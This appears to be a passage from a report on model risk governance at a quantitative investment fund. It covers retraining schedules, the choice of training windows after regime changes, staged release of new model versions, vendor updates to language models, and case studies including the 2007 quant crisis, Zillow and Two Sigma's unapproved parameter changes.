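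Halving the position was a possible compromise that would have left the fund down about 29% after another bad day or about 16% after the rebound. The best decision depended on the fund's debts as much as on its forecasts, so two managers with the same models and alarms could reasonably have chosen differently. Fresh capital also made it easier to hold the position. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's quantitative funds the following Monday.

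The right choice also depended on the strategy. In a later study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used portfolios based on five valuation factors and found evidence that the disruption began in July and lasted until the end of the year. A simulated strategy that traded very frequently lost heavily in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after it. A fast strategy could therefore recover within days, while a fund with slower positions might have faced months of disruption.

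At the example fund, a loss like Wednesday's would have triggered the 2% daily limit. The software would then have blocked new positions but left existing ones in place, which is sensible for a fund with no borrowing. Next, the chief investment officer would have looked for news that explained the price movements. If many unrelated shares move against quantitative funds without company news, forced selling is a more likely cause than a failed model, although both may be present.

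The episode also shows why the fund has to set the scoring date before it knows the outcome. A manager who sold the more leveraged portfolio on Wednesday evening would have avoided a loss of 11.43% on Thursday, but by Friday evening she would have missed a net gain of about 9.5%.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, a US property website, used an algorithm to help price homes that it bought and hoped to resell within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032. In November it announced it would close its home-buying business, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

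The role of human price review is less certain. According to press reports based on unnamed insiders, Zillow managers restricted pricing staff's freedom to change the algorithm's offers. Shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that the company had added money to the algorithm's prices to buy more homes. If both accounts are accurate, staff became less able to correct individual offers while managers raised offers across the business.

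A general increase like that is also an override, and it is much larger than a change to a single offer. Adding 2% to 9,680 offers of $400,000 each would cost about $77 million. When senior managers impose an adjustment on the whole model, an investment fund should therefore require a reason and an expiry date and score the adjustment later, just as it does when a portfolio manager cancels one order.

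## Retraining the model and approving the new version

Overrides and pauses are temporary. If the market has really changed, the example fund eventually needs a model fitted to newer data. Someone has to decide when to refit the model, how much old data to keep and whether the new version may direct $200 million.

### Schedules, triggers and continuous updating

| Method | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
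|---|---|---|
| On a schedule, such as monthly | Staff can plan the tests, and nobody picks the date to suit recent results | Refits when nothing has changed and waits when something has |
| After a trigger, such as a drift alarm | Avoids pointless new versions | Depends on the alarm, and little new data exists when it goes off |
| Continuously, after each observation | Adapts fastest | No version lasts long enough for anyone to test it |

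Retraining triggered by a drift alarm may barely alter the model soon after a regime change, because one month of the new regime gets only a sixtieth of the weight in a 60-month training window. Most drift alarms at the example fund are also false. An alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate and shrink positions than to retrain at once.

Continuous updating suits quantities that the fund can measure quickly. Its orders provide about 80 new observations of trading costs a day, so a cost estimate can safely adjust itself within hard limits. Evidence about return forecasts takes years to build up, so a model that adjusts to each day's returns mostly follows noise. The fund could update its cost estimates daily and refit its return model on a schedule, or sooner if it confirms a regime change.

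### How often retraining pays

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the question as a trade-off between two costs. Over a series of periods, the total cost is

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods),

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They compared several rules on seven data sets. The table shows results for one of them, in which a model predicts whether Australian electricity prices will rise or fall.

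| Rule | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when a test detects drift | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Retrain at a fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Forecast future accuracy, then decide | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift test does not factor in the cost of retraining, so it triggers retraining just as often when the cost is high. Regol and colleagues' rule, which forecasts how accurate the old and new models will be, had the lowest total cost on six of the seven data sets.

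They also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Over *T* periods, the best number is at most *T* − √(α/*L*), where *L* is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. With eight periods and an α of 0.9, a model whose error rate changes by at most one percentage point for each extra period of data should never be retrained.

An investment firm can use the cost comparison more easily than the forecasting rule. The electricity model was right 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the rule, so changes in its accuracy were visible. The example fund's model correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall about 51.6% of the time, and any forecast of its future accuracy would be mostly guesswork.

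Studies of retail sales also suggest that models can be retrained less often. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on sales of tens of thousands of products, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and reduced computing costs. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), finds that it can cut these costs by up to 75% and also makes forecasts more stable. These results may not apply to investment models, because rival traders can remove a pattern in share prices, whereas shoppers don't stop buying a product because a retailer has learned to predict its sales.

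Computing is a minor expense for the example fund. Suppose each new version leads the fund to replace 20% of its portfolio. Selling $40 million of shares and buying $40 million of others costs $80,000 at 0.1%, and staff time for testing adds $20,000. Suppose also that the model's expected monthly gain of $1.67 million shrinks by 1% of that amount, about $17,000, for every month since the last refit.

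| Interval between refits | Yearly cost of new versions | Yearly gains lost to ageing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.2 million | None | $1.2 million |
| 3 months | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 6 months | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| 12 months | $100,000 | $1.1 million | $1.2 million |

If *c* is the cost of a new version and *d* is the amount by which the monthly loss grows with each month of the model's age, the best interval between retrainings is about √(2*c*/*d*), or three and a half months here. Monthly retraining would be best if the model lost 10% of its gain a month instead of 1%. The fund can estimate this rate by repeating its walk-forward test with different intervals, though each interval it tries counts as another trial.

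Published studies are a poor guide to how often to retrain a model. Didisheim and colleagues refit their news-trading strategy every month, while Lyu and Lee refit their volatility models once a year. Researchers can refit a simulated model as often as their computers allow, because nobody has to approve the new version or answer for it.

### How much old data to keep after a break

The common practice of discarding all data from before a regime change can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Old data bias the estimate towards conditions that no longer hold, but they also reduce the noise in it.

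Suppose the example fund's average return above cash falls from 0.83% a month to zero, monthly volatility stays at 2.9%, and 12 months have passed. For an estimate of the current average, Pesaran and Timmermann's general formula reduces to

mean squared error = σ² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂) + [*v*₁ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)]² × *D*²,

where *v*₁ is the number of old months, *v*₂ the number of new ones, σ the volatility and *D* the change in the average. The first term is noise and the second is squared bias. With new data alone, the error is 2.9² / 12, or 0.70. With 12 old months as well, it is 2.9² / 24 + 0.25 × 0.83², or 0.52, which is about 25% lower.

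| Old months added to 12 new ones | Noise | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.54 | −22% |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.52 | −25% |
| 24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −23% |
| 108 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.63 | −10% |

Even training on all ten years of data works better than training on the new data alone. The best share of old data in the window is σ² / (2 × *v*₂ × *D*²), which is 51% here, or about 12 months of old data. In the first six months after the break, the formula gives more than 100%, so the fund should use all the old data it has.

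Pesaran and Timmermann find that data from before a break are most useful when the break is small and recent, or when volatility rises at the break. If volatility doubled to 5.8%, adding 12 months of pre-break data would cut the error by 63%. If instead the average fell to −0.65% and volatility stayed the same, adding those 12 months would raise the error by 28%.

The window with the lowest error can still be a poor guide to whether the fund should keep trading. With 12 old months in the window, the estimate averages about 0.42% a month, which implies a yearly gain of $10 million from a strategy that now earns nothing. Mean squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but this bias always favours continuing to trade. The fund can fit its model on the longer window and still check the new months separately when it decides whether to stop trading.

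All these figures assume that the fund knows when the break came and how large it was. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that the size of a recent break is hard to estimate, and that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. One approach is to compare the estimates from a short and a long window, and to use the short window if the squared gap between them exceeds a threshold. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) considers a case with equal amounts of old and new data, where the squared gap is about a quarter of the squared change in the average. At the example fund, the break would add only 0.17 to the squared gap, while chance alone would add 0.35 on average, so the test would usually miss the break.

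Methods that use the data to choose how much history to train on work better when the changes are larger. In simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), choosing the training window this way reduced a standard measure of forecast error by at least 28%, compared with using the full history, when the relationships in the data had changed. It made almost no difference when nothing had changed.

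Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest averaging the forecasts from several windows, which avoids the need to date the break. If the example fund averages its estimates from the last 12, 24, 60 and 120 months, the mean squared error falls to 0.39. That is 44% lower than with new data alone, and lower than with any single window in this example. The average gives recent months more weight but still uses ten years of data to reduce noise.

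### The dispute over complex models and short windows

A short training window limits how complex a model can be. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations for each number the model estimates. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* explains that a complex model can capture more of the true relation but needs a longer window, which brings in data from outdated regimes. When markets are most volatile, a simple model fitted to recent data can beat a complex one fitted to the full history.

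In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) found, by contrast, that more complex models performed better on data outside the training window. They started with 15 variables, such as dividend yields and the previous month's return, and turned them into as many as 12,000 inputs by taking sines and cosines of random combinations. They refitted the model every month, on as little as 12 months of data, to decide how much to invest in the US stock market. By the rule of thumb above, 12,000 inputs would need at least 2,000 years of monthly data, yet the simulated strategy still did well. The working-paper version attributes much of the gain to the models' ability to predict recessions.

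Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learns almost nothing from those 12 months. When a model of this kind has far more inputs than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar conditions in each past month were to conditions now. The similarity of two months is approximately

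exp(−2 × distance²),

where distance measures how far apart the original 15 variables are. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. Most of these variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The strategy therefore buys after recent gains, which is known as momentum. It also invests less when the variables become volatile, because past months then look less similar. In Nagel's view, that explains why it tends to leave the market before recessions.

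Nagel tested this in two ways. First, he altered the market's returns so that gains tended to precede losses. The refitted model still bought after gains and earned less than its market exposure alone would predict. Second, he removed most of the variables' predictive content but kept the way they drift over time, and the strategy performed nearly as well as before. A simple rule with declining weights on the past 12 monthly returns, scaled down when the variables were volatile, reproduced most of the strategy's abnormal returns.

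Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, add that the complex models fail to beat the average past return as a forecast. They attribute the original strategy's success to its correlation with that average, which arises because the inputs are not centred on zero. When the inputs are centred, the strategy loses its forecasting power. They also argue that counting inputs exaggerates a model's complexity. A penalty on large coefficients can make a model with 1,000 inputs behave as though it had one adjustable number, while an unpenalised model with 15 inputs has 16 adjustable numbers.

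In a related criticism of Kelly and Malamud's work, Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears if one first averages the forecasts from many random sets of inputs. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. That is a fair point about how to define complexity, but it doesn't explain why the model bought after gains in data where losses followed gains.

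The evidence favours Nagel's view of 12-month windows for a single market index. It applies less to the example fund, which forecasts 1,500 shares and so has 1,500 returns to learn from each month. Nagel accepts that a shorter history may be enough when a model can compare many shares, but he warns that even decades of data may not be enough to learn very complex relations. The fund can run his reversal test on its own model. If the refitted model makes the same trades when the pattern is reversed, it is not learning from the newer data.

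### How retraining does harm

The first danger of retraining is that the model fits noise. With a 12-month window, each monthly refit drops one month and adds another, which typically moves the estimated average monthly return by 0.34 percentage points, or about 4 points a year, even if nothing has changed in the market. With a 60-month window, the estimate moves by only 0.07 points. The fund pays trading costs each time it acts on such a change.

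A short training window also excludes rare crises. The example fund's last stressed period ended in February 2023, so from March 2026 a 36-month window contains only calm months. The refitted model may look better than the previous one because its training data contains no crisis losses. The fund can keep crisis months in the training data permanently, at a lower weight, and remove them only for the out-of-regime test.

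The fund's own trades distort the data too. Suppose it spends ten days buying $1 million of shares in a small company and makes up a fifth of each day's trading. By the rule of thumb used in the crowding example, its orders push the price up by about 1.3%. When the model is next refitted, this rise is treated as a successful forecast. The model then predicts higher returns for similar companies, so the fund buys more of them. The gain disappears when the fund tries to sell. To measure the effect, the fund can skip one in twenty of its small orders at random and compare the returns on those shares with the returns on the ones it bought.

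Finally, retraining makes the earlier validation out of date. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that most governance frameworks at asset managers rely on a model behaving consistently between validations, which a regularly retrained model does not. If the example fund refits monthly but validates once a year, it trades on eleven of its twelve yearly versions without fully testing them. Formal governance policies may also be rare. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings reported having one.

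### Releasing a new version

The example fund could release each refitted model as follows:

1. The developers freeze the data, code and settings. Software calculates a fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
2. The validator reruns the backtests and out-of-regime tests on the frozen version and adds every setting the developers tried to the count of trials.
3. The new version runs as a challenger on the same data as the live model.
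4. The validator compares the positions, orders and returns of the two models.
5. The independent validator recommends approval or rejection in writing, and the chief investment officer decides.
6. The new version takes over the fund's money in stages.
7. The old version keeps running without trading, so that the fund can go back to it.

The comparison in step 4 has to include positions because it takes too long to tell two similar models apart by their returns alone. Suppose the two versions' returns have a correlation of 0.95 and the new version would raise the Sharpe ratio from 1.0 to 1.2. The difference between their returns would average 2% a year, with a volatility of 3.2%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the fund would need more than 15 years to detect the improvement.

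The new version's positions differ from the current version's on the first day. The validator should check what share of the portfolio the new version would replace and ask for the reason behind each of the ten largest changes. For example, if it would sell an entire $3 million holding in a retailer, the cause may be a new pattern in the data or a missing profit report, and a week of returns would not be enough to tell which.

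| Stage | Money the new version directs | Minimum time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | None | 5 trading days | Someone has explained every large difference in positions |
| First release | $20 million | 5 trading days | Orders and trading costs match the tests |
| Second release | $100 million | 5 trading days | The same, and the risk officer agrees |
| Full release | $200 million | Until the next version | – |

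A software fault that lost 3% in a day would cost $600,000 on the $20 million in the first release, instead of $6 million on $200 million. The staged release cannot show whether the forecasts are good, because $20 million earns about $38,000 above cash in an average week, while ordinary volatility moves its value by about $280,000.

This timetable is another argument against monthly retraining. Each version would direct the whole fund for about eleven trading days before the next one began to replace it, compared with more than fifty under quarterly retraining.

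The fund should decide in advance what would make it return to the old version, such as rejected orders or turnover far above the tested level. A small loss is not a good trigger, because even a sound model often has a losing week. The risk officer should be able to restore the old version without anyone else's sign-off, since the fund has already approved it. If the fund retrained because a change in market regime had made the old version unreliable, it needs a different fallback, such as a simpler model it has already validated or smaller positions.

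### Which changes need full validation

Full validation of every refit would take up much of the validator's year, so the fund has to match the checks to the change:

| Change | Checks before release |
|---|---|
| Newer data, with the same code and settings | Automatic rerun of the tests, challenger run, comparison of positions |
| A different training window or another setting | The same, plus a review of the reasons and of every alternative tried |
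| A new input, type of model, objective, market or outside language model | Full validation |
| An urgent repair of a fault | Review by a second person before release, then full validation within five trading days |

The first row needs a safeguard because small changes accumulate, as the EU's markets regulator warns. Suppose each monthly version's forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with the previous version's, and the changes are unrelated to one another. Each refit looks minor, but the correlation with the original falls to 0.89 after six months and 0.78 after a year. The validator should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed full validation, and repeat full validation when the correlation falls below, say, 0.9.

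### Language models that a vendor updates

A fund that uses a vendor's language model may get a new version without retraining anything. At the AI Consortium's February 2026 meeting, members discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. They also discussed how SS1/23, the Bank of England's principles on model risk for banks, applies to the parts of such a system. These include the prompts (the instructions a firm gives the model) and the retrieval layer, which selects documents for the model to read. A firm can change either one itself, so both belong in the frozen files.

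Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that retrains its return model every month on numbers that a licensed language model extracts from the news. If the vendor upgrades the language model, the strategy's returns may change without setting off any alert, because no single component is faulty. For example, the return model may have learned that a score of 0.8 means very good news, but the upgraded language model scores the same news 0.6.

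The next refit doesn't solve the problem, because a 60-month training window would combine 59 months of scores from the old version with one month from the new one. The fund has to rescore its whole news archive with the new version before it refits. As in any test of a language model, only results from the period after the new version's training cutoff are reliable evidence.

The fund should ask for a contract that fixes the model version and sets a minimum notice period for updates. It should also send the model the same 500 stored news items every day and compare the answers with earlier ones to check that the version has not changed. If an update altered 2% of answers, a test of 100 items would miss it about 13% of the time, but a test of 500 would almost never miss it. Some language models vary their answers even without an update, so the fund first has to measure the normal variation.

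A vendor may also withdraw the old version. If it gives only two weeks' notice, the fund can't finish its three-week staged release in time. The fund therefore needs a validated version of its return model that works without the language model's scores. A fund could instead run an openly available language model on its own computers, where no vendor can change it, but it would have to maintain the model itself and might have to accept a weaker one.

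### Unapproved changes at Two Sigma

Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes the findings of the SEC's order against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm with more than $60 billion under management. Only the engineering team could update the code of live models, but some of the models' parameters were in a separate database that researchers and other staff could edit without approval.

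Employees warned senior management about this in early 2019. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions, but the firm did not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this". That June an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff reversed the changes before the market opened, and the firm then allowed only certain engineers access and required a written request for each change.

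Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller at Two Sigma changed parameters in 14 live models. These parameters controlled how far each model's forecasts differed from those of the firm's other models, to keep the firm from buying too much or too little of the same share. He made some of the changes directly and submitted the required requests for others, knowing, according to the SEC, that the requests "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". The firm discovered the changes only when it began to monitor the database in August 2023.

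As a result, some client funds and accounts made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others made $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, according to the SEC (2025). Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings, and a spokesperson said the firm had reported the problem itself.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) announces a complaint alleging that the modeller, Jian Wu, made his models copy others' forecasts while presenting them as original, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. In an earlier court petition, Wu's lawyer said that Two Sigma had no policy covering the changes and blamed any losses on its "abysmally weak controls".

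Monitoring returns might not have exposed the changes, because the affected accounts gained more than they lost overall. Comparing the models' forecasts would have been more likely to expose them, because when one model starts to copy another, their forecasts become noticeably more correlated. At the example fund, software would also compare the fingerprint of the live code and parameters with that of the approved version every morning, and block trading if they differed.

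That check fails if someone approves a bad change without reading the request. The fund can test its approvers, as it tests its manager, by occasionally submitting a change request with a deliberate flaw, such as a parameter ten times too large, and recording whether anyone questions it.
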